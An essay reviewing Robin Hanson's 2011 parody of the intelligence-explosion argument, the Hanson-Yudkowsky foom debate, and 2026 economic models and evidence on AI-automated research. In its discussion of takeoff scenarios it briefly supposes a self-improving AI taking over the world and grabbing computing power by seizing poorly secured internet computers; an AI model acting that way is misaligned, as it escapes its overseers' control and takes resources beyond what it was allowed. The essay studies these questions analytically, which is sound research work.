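# Robin Hanson's "The Betterness Explosion" (2011) and the case against recursive self-improvement

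## What the 2011 post says and the debate it came from

*The Betterness Explosion* is a short essay that Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, posted on his blog, Overcoming Bias, on 21 June 2011. It satirizes the idea that a machine could improve its own intelligence so quickly that it would take over the world. Hanson imagines a person who discovers a theory of how to be better, applies it to everything, and soon rules the world. Nobody worries about such a person, yet Hanson argues that the worry about self-improving machines rests on much the same story, with "intelligence" in place of "betterness".

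Hanson names no opponent in the post, but it is part of his long dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The two had once shared the blog.

### The idea under dispute

The idea predates their debate. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Yudkowsky later quoted this passage near the start of a technical report.

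Recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own ability to make further improvements to itself, drives the explosion. Yudkowsky explained it with an example in a December 2008 blog post, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming task, except that the AI uses the old algorithm for its own memories. If it succeeds, it can install the new algorithm in itself and start the next task with a better memory.

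Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest collects the same sum every year, so the total y grows linearly, y = m·t. An investor who uses the interest to buy more bonds gets dy/dt = m·y, and the total grows exponentially. Yudkowsky used these equations to explain why past trends might be a poor guide to a future with a feedback loop that the past lacked, but he did not think anyone could forecast a self-improving AI by solving them.

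Some researchers now use "recursive self-improvement" more broadly. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord applies it to AI research at every level of automation, from humans still doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. In this sense, recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion, a rapid, accelerating rise in machine intelligence.

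The debaters called an intelligence explosion a "foom" only if it was both very fast and local, meaning that the gains stay with one system or one small team instead of spreading through the economy. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post *recursion magic* explained the word as the sound of a flash ignition. By "fast" Yudkowsky meant "a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The result would be a machine far smarter than anything else around, able to quickly deliver technology that humans would need decades to develop. He thought that self-improvement should either peter out or accelerate rapidly, because only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would hold it to a steady pace in between. Hanson objected to the claim that the gains would stay local, whereas most critics, Yudkowsky noted, objected to the speed.

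### From the 2008 debate to the 2013 book

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the matter on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman. Both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. According to the summary Kaj Sotala wrote for them, in 2008 Hanson put that chance below 1 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. Hanson's 2011 parody gives no probabilities or dates.

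Hanson often argued by describing a scenario parallel to self-improving AI and asking why anyone should believe one and not the other. In November 2008 he used UberTool, an invented company that improves its own tools in secret. In February 2010 he used cities, in a post called "Is the City-ularity Near?" that is close to a first draft of *The Betterness Explosion*. He noted that the land around New York was worth some $28 trillion in 2006, mainly because of how people have organised the city, and that nobody understands at a deep level why it works so well. He then imagined some very clever people finding a mathematical theory of cities. They could design a city so attractive that everyone would pay to move there, spend the profits on a better theory and then on a war machine, and enslave the rest of us. The parody concluded that friendly people must find the theory first. Hanson's serious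 point was that cities work well because people have got a great many details right, and he thought minds were similar.

The betterness post followed in June 2011, eight days before an in-person debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, dates the post to 21 June, and the transcript of the debate is dated 29 June. (*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a web page by Dai and Crowley with the same title as the book, gives "Wednesday June 30", but that Wednesday was the 29th.) The post was therefore not a report on the debate or a reply to it, and if anything it influenced what Hanson said there. In his closing remarks, he doubted that one person in a basement would find "some grand formula, some grand theory of architecture", which is nearly the language of the post, and his write-up of 3 July links to the post.

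The institute published the collected debate as a free book in 2013, with the blog posts, the Jane Street transcript, Sotala's summary and Yudkowsky's technical report. The city parody has its own chapter, but the betterness post appears only as that link.

### The post step by step

Hanson begins by observing that everyone wants things to be better, yet billions of people work year after year to improve a few of them slightly. He then supposes that they have done so poorly only because they lacked the right "grand unified theory of betterness". In his scenario, someone one day discovers the basics of such a theory and uses it to improve their health, wealth, sexiness, organisation and work ethic. More important, Hanson says, they also use it to improve the theory itself. The improved theory makes them a better theorist, so they can improve it again. This loop has the same structure as Good's,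 in which a machine designs a better machine.

After several rounds the gains spread from hair, jokes and sleep to more serious things. The person might start a business and get better at winning over investors, customers and employees, or might make better investments. He might run for office, get better at getting elected, and then run his city or nation better. Or he might create a weapon, a revolution or an army and conquer whoever opposes him. In any of these ways he could soon "own, rule, or conquer the world". This is the betterness explosion, and Hanson draws the solemn moral that the first person to find a good theory of betterness had better be "a very nice generous person who will treat the rest of us well".

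Readers of the 2008 debate would have recognised that moral. Yudkowsky worked on what he called Friendly AI, the attempt to design an AI whose values fit ours. The work looked urgent largely because he expected the first AI that took off would dominate everything else.

Hanson then concedes that all this "might sound silly", because people have little reason to expect a useful general theory of betterness beyond what they already know. He adds that betterness is mostly a concept about us and what we want, so there is no reason it should correspond to something in the world that a researcher could make powerful discoveries about.

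Hanson then writes that some "smart well-meaning folks" do worry about a very similar scenario, except that they talk about intelligence. They worry that someone with a powerful theory of intelligence could build one creature that is good at making itself more intelligent, and that within days or weeks it could do pretty much anything, including take over the world. Hanson notes that this goes beyond expecting many future creatures to be more mentally capable than people are now, or expecting the world to get better at making itself more capable at an increasing rate. He never uses the word "foom" in the post, but the speed and the single creature match Yudkowsky's description of it.

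Hanson puts "intelligence" in quotation marks because he thinks people who tell this story use it to mean little more than "betterness", or at least mental betterness. He believes that in ordinary usage, too, calling a machine, person, company or nation intelligent mostly means that it has many useful mental or computational capabilities, not one specific capability called intelligence. Making something broadly smarter therefore means improving many separate abilities, and Hanson knows of no method that usually does this quickly or easily.

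He allows one exception, which is that removing something artificial that holds a mind back can improve many abilities at once, as when a heavily drugged person comes off the drug. Otherwise, he says, theories that help people improve capabilities usually cover a narrow range of them, and very general and useful theories are quite rare.

### The argument in outline

Without the jokes, the post comes to roughly this:

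1. The feared scenario requires a powerful general theory of intelligence, which one machine can use to improve itself again and again.
2. "Intelligence" refers to a wide range of mental capabilities and not to one capability.
3. Making something broadly more intelligent therefore means improving many different capabilities.
4. Unless someone is merely removing an artificial restriction, improving many different capabilities at once is very hard, and theories that make it possible are rare.
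5. Nobody has yet given clear indications that such a theory of intelligence exists, any more than a theory of betterness.
6. So people should not take the fear of a sudden takeover by one self-improving machine especially seriously until clearer indications appear.

Hanson's conclusion is about how seriously to take the fear of an intelligence explosion, and he says he is not calling such an event impossible. His parody shifts the burden of proof. A reader who laughs at the betterness explosion has to identify a relevant difference between the two stories or give evidence that a general theory of intelligence can be found.

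Yudkowsky disliked arguments of this kind. In a June 2012 comment, he complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the analogy that suits it and refuses to look at the mechanism. Hanson answered in February 2013 that he did not believe in one true analogy. He preferred concepts that a community of researchers had already found useful, especially in studying economic growth, over ones made up for the occasion. The two disagreed about who had the burden of proof, and Hanson takes his side of that question for granted in the 2011 post.

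The first premise also fits Yudkowsky's case less well than the parody suggests. In December 2008 he had described other ways a takeoff might begin. A slowly improving AI might gain far more computing power, for example by taking over poorly secured computers on the internet. Or programmers who only partly understood what they were doing might build a machine from tricks that happened to work, and the machine might then find improvements that supported one another. In that second scenario, the machine comes to a real understanding of intelligence only late in the process. Hanson used a more careful premise in his write-up after Jane Street. He asked how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are, and imagined an AI that uses each insight to find the next. The joke about a single grand theory applies less directly to a chain of insights, although the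 doubt about general methods remains.

The post also lacks a separate argument against the claim that foom would be "local", which, according to Yudkowsky, was the part Hanson objected to. It doesn't explain why rivals would copy the better person's theory, trade with him, or catch up. Within the story, the discoverer does conquer the world, and the story is absurd only because no such theory seems to exist. Hanson gives his reasons for expecting gains to spread in his other writings.

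In the post, Hanson does not object to more capable future minds or faster growth in the world's abilities, which he distinguishes from the scenario he is mocking. He does not forecast them either, though he remarks that growth rates have sped up over the long run of history. He was more explicit at Jane Street, where he said that growth could become very fast on a world scale and that the issue was how local it would be. His write-up a few days later states that "future superintelligences will exist". The blogger who announced the free book at Econlib (2013) agreed with him that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in a decentralised way, but was surprised that he considered it plausible at all. The post's exception for artificial restrictions also leaves open the possibility, which Hanson does not consider, that an early AI might be hobbled in a way that a single change could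 fix.

Hanson compares AI with firms in UberTool (2008) and in his interview with Hanania, but not in the 2011 post. The post lists companies among the things that people call intelligent, and a business among the ventures that the better person might start, but it makes no claim about how fast firms improve themselves. In the interview, dated March 2023 in *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, a list on his university web page, he called any ordinary corporation "a superintelligence of sorts" that improves itself only slowly.

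## Whether intelligence is one thing that can be raised

Hanson's parody depends on the claim that "intelligence", like "better", sums up what people value without naming anything a researcher could adjust. The comparison is much weaker if general ability exists as a shared cause of performance on many mental tasks, because raising it would then improve performance on most of them together.

### The missing knob

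In 2023, Hanania read some of this part of the post aloud to Hanson and asked whether he meant that intelligence has many facets. Hanson answered that some abstractions refer to things in the world that people can influence, while others only describe our hopes. A nice world, he said, is one that is nice to somebody, and there is no "knob" to turn that would make it nicer for everybody.

Hanson was less critical of the concept of intelligence than of niceness. He granted that it can describe a real ability to do many kinds of mental tasks. In that sense Walmart is intelligent, because it employs many capable people, and the United States is more intelligent still. Intelligence in this sense is a general capacity, like a firm's wealth. A richer firm can do more of almost everything, but no firm gets rich just by wanting to. Hanson thought people should likewise ask how a machine that sets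 out to become smarter would actually do it.

This position is milder than the one in the post, where "intelligence" means little more than mental betterness. It is also harder to refute, since those who hold it accept that intelligence is real and claim only that it is difficult to raise.

Hanson also accepted that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Yudkowsky had used this fact at Jane Street as a reason to expect powerful undiscovered insights into the design of minds. In his July 2011 write-up, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson offered other explanations. Clever people may tend to marry each other, skill at one task may help with another, or brains may differ in some overall chemical resource. He saw little reason to think that people with high IQs have a feature of brain architecture that others lack. Still, a chemical resource that helped with every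 task would be a general ability in the full sense, though its owner couldn't do much to change it.

### Why most knowledge is specific

Hanson's other argument came from Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher whose 1980s program Eurisko could revise some of its own rules of thumb. Lenat pictured knowledge as a hierarchy, with a few very abstract concepts at the top and many specific ones below. Hanson's example was a coal plant. Its managers need some physics, which applies to every plant, but they also need to know where the pipes come in and when each employee works. Useful knowledge is mostly of this specific kind. General discoveries have more impact, so weighting innovations by impact places the typical one higher in the hierarchy, but Hanson thought it was still not very high.

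An insight into intelligence in general would be among the most abstract, alongside basic decision theory and basic facts about algorithms. Hanson agreed that such an insight would improve many abilities at once, but he doubted that many were left to find. He also wondered whether concentrating on abstract questions would speed up their discovery, or whether insights arrive at random from all levels of abstraction. Abstractions often come late. People built working steam engines before they invented thermodynamics to explain them. Thermodynamics alone would not have been enough to build one, because the builder also has to know the temperatures at which different materials melt.

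The argument is persuasive against a theory that would make everything easy, but weaker against a general method for acquiring specific knowledge, because a way of learning can apply widely even if each thing it teaches is narrow. People might also discover such a method long before anyone can explain why it works, as happened with the steam engine.

### Is the comparison fair?

A commenter on the 2011 post objected that betterness is too incoherent a concept to support any conclusion about intelligence. A theory of betterness would need a single mechanism behind better tea, better cars, better planets and better girlfriends, which the commenter thought was hardly even an idea. Mechanisms that support intelligent behaviour, the commenter argued, plainly do exist, and it makes sense to ask whether improving them would raise performance in general. Hanson replied that "theories of betterness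 can exist, but are unlikely to add great power". The commenter quoted this back to him and gave up, complaining that he had just used the empty concept again.

The reader was right that the parody proves nothing by itself. But Hanson's reply turns the dispute into a more useful one, because people can find out how much power a theory adds.

Yudkowsky defined intelligence in a way that avoids the charge of being a mere compliment. As Kaj Sotala summarises it in Hanson and Yudkowsky, an optimisation process hits very small targets in a very large space of possibilities. Someone who combines atoms at random will soon make a molecule that contains carbon, because such molecules are a large fraction of all molecules, but could go on for the lifetime of the universe without making a living cat. The smaller the fraction of possibilities that count as success, the more optimisation power it takes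 to succeed reliably. Sotala compares this with Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, under which an intelligent agent finds actions that earn high rewards in a wide variety of environments. Yudkowsky also separated the resources a process uses, such as computing power, from its efficiency in using them. Humans make up a tiny share of the Earth's living matter, yet an engineer can design in an afternoon what natural selection would need millions of years to produce, if it could produce it at all.

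Yudkowsky thought this efficiency carried over to problems evolution had never prepared us for. The chess champion Garry Kasparov could compete with the computer Deep Blue while examining about two moves a second, a tiny fraction of the machine's rate. Evolution did not select his ancestors for chess, so he must have been using brain systems that evolved for other purposes.

Hanson doubted that optimisation power was a useful concept, because it rested on a handful of events, most of them in the distant past. He offered culture as another explanation for the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Humans could accumulate insights because they had language to pass them on precisely and free hands to use them. Culture brings little benefit until a species has enough of it, so a modest difference between brains could have had enormous effects.

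Yudkowsky's definition answers the charge that intelligence is only about what we want, because once someone has fixed a set of targets, anyone can count how often a system hits them. But it measures performance, and good performance on many tasks could come from one cause or many. *Foom & Doom 1*, a more recent essay defending a sudden local takeoff, goes further and argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", with the human brain as proof that such a thing can exist. This directly contradicts Hanson's view. The essay also says that nobody has discovered this core yet, so it is unlikely to persuade someone who is waiting for clearer evidence that there is one.

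### Cyc and the bet on content

Eurisko convinced Lenat that researchers overrate architecture, the overall design of an AI, and that programs learn slowly mainly because they have so little knowledge. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts and rules into a computer by hand. In *Cyc*, an essay on the project's history, Liu calls the project the greatest monument to logical AI. Lenat predicted that Cyc would eventually have enough knowledge to learn by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments, according to passages from Liu quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025).

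Hanson defended Lenat's Cyc project in a December 2008 post, "I Heart Cyc". He found Lenat's theory reasonable and thought no other source of knowledge came near Cyc in size, scope and integration. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot mattered anywhere near as much as Lenat believed. But Cyc seemed to him to hold only a small fraction of human common sense, so he had little hope of human-level AI soon.

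Yudkowsky responded scathingly, proposing to replace every English name in an AI program with a random symbol and see what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before. He thought the test would show that Cyc contained knowledge of a few simple mathematical objects and none of the real world. Hanson answered that the same treatment would destroy anybody's ability to hold a conversation, so it was a poor test of the knowledge behind conversation. He thought nobody knew whether answering encyclopedia questions was the best weak ability to build first.

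Cyc did not succeed. Liu estimates that the project took 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years over four decades to produce some 30 million rules, and finds no evidence that the system ever became generally intelligent. The secrecy of Cycorp, Lenat's company, makes this harder to judge. Marcus is more sympathetic in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*. He credits Lenat as the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI (AI that manipulates explicit, language-like statements) work.

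Cyc's failure counts more against writing knowledge in by hand than against the broader view Hanson set out in July 2011. He already allowed then that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. He argued that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. He cited Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and an essay by the computer scientist Peter Norvig on how masses of data beat elegant theories. He predicted that future superintelligences would get their broad abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", and that new architectures would add comparatively little. His emphasis on content and computation has held up much better than his support for Cyc.

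### One network, many abilities

Language models got their content from raw text. In the main stage of training, called pretraining, a neural network reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training software then adjusts the network's parameters so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. The standard measure of failure is the pretraining loss, L. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, it is

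L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Lower is better. Perplexity, e^L, is the same measure on another scale. A perplexity of 10 means the network is, on average, about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

The training text contains arithmetic, law and French, though the formula has no term for any of them. It helps to be able to calculate when predicting the end of a worked calculation, and to know both languages when predicting a translation. The network uses the same parameters for every passage, so what it learns from one kind of text can help it with another. As researchers enlarged the networks and trained them on more text, the loss fell and performance improved on a wide range of tasks for which nobody had written a separate program.

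Pretraining is evidence against the premise, because one procedure improved many different capacities together. *The Betterness Explosion* allows for broad improvement only when someone removes an artificial restriction, like a drug that clouds the mind, and pretraining removed no such restriction. It did not come from a grand theory of intelligence, and researchers still can't fully explain why it works so well, but a self-improving machine that had a method would not need an explanation. Hanson can fairly reply that the method took enormous amounts of data and computation, as he had said it would. In 2023 he named internet text as one of the few places with enough data for machine learning to do well.

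Writers disagree about how unified the resulting ability is. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued for treating intelligence as a fairly general ability in both people and machines, partly because scores on the mathematical and verbal halves of the SAT, an American college admissions test, correlate at 0.72. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* answers that human abilities correlate because human brains all have roughly the same design, while AI systems do not. Its example is an imagined "football quotient" with a written part and a physical part. GPT-4, the leading language model at the time, might score in the top one percent on the written part but could not take the physical part. The essay dismisses the question of whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car because the two are too different to compare.

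The same essay concedes that "intelligence" is a useful concept for comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4. This concession matters a great deal for Hanson's premise, because a system that improves itself produces new versions of the same kind of system, and between GPT-2 and GPT-4 the abilities did rise together. A commenter on the essay suggested that the amount of computation may play the role in AI that a common factor plays in human test scores. He also thought that treating intelligence as a bundle of capacities only slightly weakens the case for an intelligence explosion, since a machine could improve the whole bundle.

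Language models get their abilities partly from pretraining and partly from reinforcement learning, which rewards them for successful answers and actions. If each ability needed its own round of reinforcement learning, their progress would be more like the many separate improvements Hanson describes.

### Having general ability and raising it cheaply

Whether general ability exists is a separate question from whether a system can cheaply raise its own. Language models do seem to have general ability, to a considerable degree. Hanson's case is much stronger on the second question, because the proven way to make a language model broadly more capable is to train a larger one on more data. That takes chips, electricity and money, which a model can't get just by thinking harder.

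Hanania gave Hanson the usual reply, that a machine might think a million times faster than a person and absorb everything ever written. Hanson said this assumes there is an algorithm that makes you smarter when you run it, so that running it faster makes you smarter sooner, and he asked whether any such algorithm exists. Pretraining is closer to one than anything he was considering in 2011. But it only extracts what is already in the data, and Hanson pointed out that a machine that needs to know more must learn from people who already know it or try things out in the world, which is slow.

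Another route is to find a training method that reaches a lower loss with the same chips and text. This work is mostly mathematics, programming and experiments, and AI systems can do some of it. A better training method sits near the top of Lenat's hierarchy because it can improve everything the network learns afterwards. Hanson was probably right that discoveries at that level are rare compared with specific ones. But a self-improving system would only need them to be frequent enough, and easy enough to find, that each one offsets some of the effort of finding the next.

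## Whether people, firms and AI research can improve themselves quickly

An intelligence explosion requires more than an occasional better training method. Each improvement has to bring the next one sooner, even though researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. Hanson doubted that this would happen, because people and organisations have long tried to improve themselves, with modest results.

### People, firms and toolmakers

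In his 2023 interview with Hanania, Hanson said that someone who wants to be smarter can do little except learn and practise. A large firm is already more capable than any person, and it can also hire better managers, buy better equipment and copy what works elsewhere. Firms have a strong financial reason to do these things, yet they improve themselves slowly.

Hanson had made the same point in 2008, when he asked readers to imagine being venture capitalists reviewing the business plan of a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to use each round of tools to build the next, selling almost nothing until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He noted that tools help improve other tools throughout the economy, and that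 a group of them occasionally improves very fast, but that these bursts usually run out.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer best known for inventing the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to augment human intellect, and he later led a team that built computer tools partly to help itself build better ones. In 1968 the team showed an audience of computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought conditions for a takeoff were nearly ideal, since the technology was new and powerful and Engelbart had foreseen much of what it would become. The inventions eventually came into wide use, but the team's own progress never accelerated into a takeoff.

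Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was "insufficiently recursive". Better screens and editors helped the engineers record and share their ideas, but the ideas still came from the same brains. Arithmetic supports him. If a tool eliminates a fraction p of the work of making the next tool, that work goes 1/(1 − p) times as fast. If engineers spend a tenth of their week typing, an editor that eliminates all the typing makes them only 1.11 times as fast, and no later editor can add to that. A language model that does some of the thinking can eliminate a much larger fraction of the work.

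People who expect an intelligence explosion also object to the comparison with people and firms. They say programmers can copy, inspect and rewrite an AI, which nobody can do with a brain. Copying is the strongest part of this reply. A laboratory can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow, while a firm can't duplicate a brilliant engineer.

It has turned out to be harder for an AI to inspect and rewrite itself. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that replaces its own memory algorithm, which requires a program with a distinct part that handles memory. A language model's abilities depend on billions of parameters together, and researchers who can read every parameter can still explain only a little of what the parameters do. An AI that works on its successor therefore proceeds much as human researchers do. It changes the training code or the data, runs experiments and trains again.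 The speed of self-improvement then depends on how much faster research goes with more and better researchers.

### A model of research that speeds itself up

In 2023 Hanson also pointed out that doubling the number of researchers doesn't necessarily double growth. Economic history supports him. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep growth steady.

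A simple model shows what this implies for AI. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by its efficiency, so that when A doubles, a laboratory needs half the computing power to reach the same ability. Let R be research effort. The growth rate of A is

g = c · R^a · A^(−b)

where c is a constant, a is the returns to research effort, and b is how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves.

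In an invented case with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, doubling research effort R alone multiplies the growth rate g by 2^0.6, or about 1.52, which is well short of double, as Hanson said. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency A lets the laboratory run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A, and g varies as A^(a−b). Each time A doubles, the extra effort multiplies growth by about 1.52, and the greater difficulty of finding new ideas multiplies it by about 0.76. Together they multiply growth by about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last.

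With a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, the two factors are 1.32 and 0.66, so growth falls and each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last. Doubling the researchers gives less than double the growth in both cases, so Hanson's observation is consistent with both. Research that AI fully automates speeds itself up if a is greater than b and slows down if a is smaller.

Even in the accelerating case, progress is far from foom at first. If the first doubling takes a year, the pace reaches one doubling every six months only after five doublings and nearly four years. Taken literally, the equation then allows infinitely many doublings before the end of the eighth year, so one of its assumptions must fail before that happens. To reach a doubling every week, the software would have to become nearly 400 million times as efficient as it was at the start. Evidence that progress accelerates would not show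 that this much improvement is possible.

### When chips for experiments are scarce

In the model above, research effort is all thinking. But researchers also have to test their ideas, which takes a lot of computing power. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs took 10 percent.

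Suppose research effort depends equally on the number of AI researchers, N, and the computing power available for experiments, E, so that R = √(N·E), and the laboratory cannot get more chips. When A doubles, N doubles but E does not, so R rises by a factor of only 1.41. With the favourable values a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, each doubling now takes about 1.07 times as long as the last, so progress no longer accelerates. If extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, R does not rise at all and each doubling takes 1.32 times as long.

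How far clever researchers can substitute for experiments is therefore crucial, but nobody has measured it well. Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025, using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. They also cite a 2025 estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining algorithms had improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. If so, some discoveries help only a laboratory that keeps adding chips.

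Progress can also stall because AI is good at improving only some parts of the process. Suppose training depends on two steps that use equal amounts of computing. If AI nearly eliminates the computing needed for one step but doesn't improve the other, the total falls by about half and then stops falling. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", much like the bursts among tools that Hanson described in 2008.

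### Estimates of the parameters

Researchers can estimate the ratio a/b from past growth. If software has improved at a steady rate, then R^a must have grown just fast enough to offset the fall in A^(−b), so a/b equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to have roughly tripled each year, which puts a/b at about 1, on the border between the two invented cases.

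They ask how much research effort rises when models become more capable, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They do not assume that research effort is proportional to A, because people still do much of the research. Multiplying software efficiency by e, about 2.7, adds roughly 6.5 points to the ECI score. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

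The actual figure seems to be lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but they think the gain per point is rising.

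This conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of past software progress. Another 2026 estimate they list, which covers the whole development process rather than just pretraining, is tenfold a year. With the same growth in research effort, that would put a/b at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent a point, below the 9 percent they estimate. On the other hand, research effort may have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The available numbers are consistent with research being either above or below the threshold.

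### Evidence from AI-assisted research in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Their success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

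These are task success rates, so they do not mean that AI has automated 46 percent of OpenAI's research. The figure excludes projects that take weeks and work that researchers kept for themselves, such as choosing what to investigate. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over. They may hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would make the success rate understate the agents' progress. Or researchers may have learned which tasks agents do well, which could raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved. OpenAI says that "humans are still central to AI development", as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

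Output is also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, argued from this figure in a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* that coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. That is a large gain, though far smaller than eightfold, and the estimate depends on modelling assumptions about how code contributes to research.

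Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested something closer to scientific judgement. They gave AI models eight open-ended research problems, on topics such as selecting pretraining data and adapting already trained models. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, kept the same across runs, carried them out. Each run had 40 hours on a single high-end chip. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked with the same coding agent and budget. They used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

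Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means roughly that it needed less than half as much experimental computing to reach the same score. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

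This is a measure of research efficiency, which matters when chips are scarce because an AI that learns more from each experiment needs to run fewer. Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and found that, if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, progress would sustain its own acceleration over most of the plausible range. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, this happens only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of the spending.

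Other results from the same study are less dramatic. The quality of the models' final solutions, ignoring how much computing they used, doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The researchers also checked 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so this doesn't show that the models were less inventive than people, but it does mean that the test provides little evidence about major discoveries. The problems also came with a fast, reliable score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, two models' efficiency fell by roughly half, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

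Neither study measures how fast AI as a whole is improving, but pretraining loss comes closer to doing so. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's figures for how well its base models predict text from the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. In their fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

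The speed-up looks large partly because progress had been so slow before. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became much more useful. Those gains came mostly from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't capture, as Kaplan (2026) of Anthropic stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it measured the loss on a small amount of text.

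Two broader capability indices, the ECI and the MCI, do not show the break in trend that appears in OpenAI's loss, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). METR researchers hypothesized in December that models may differ in how well they use additional output.

Even if the speed-up is real, the loss curve does not show that AI caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, using computing power it had not yet put into larger training runs. The commenter does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation has to be more convincing than this one. It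 fits a sudden break early in 2026 at least as well as a feedback loop does, since a feedback loop would more naturally cause gradual acceleration.

AI progress may speed up for reasons other than AI's help with research. The ECI scores of the leading models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were still too weak to explain it. Epoch AI, the research institute that maintains the index, notes that laboratories had begun to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer around then. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up in late 2025, and many people credited coding agents. A commenter in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, asks why this was not just the same change in training methods, which Anthropic made later than OpenAI.

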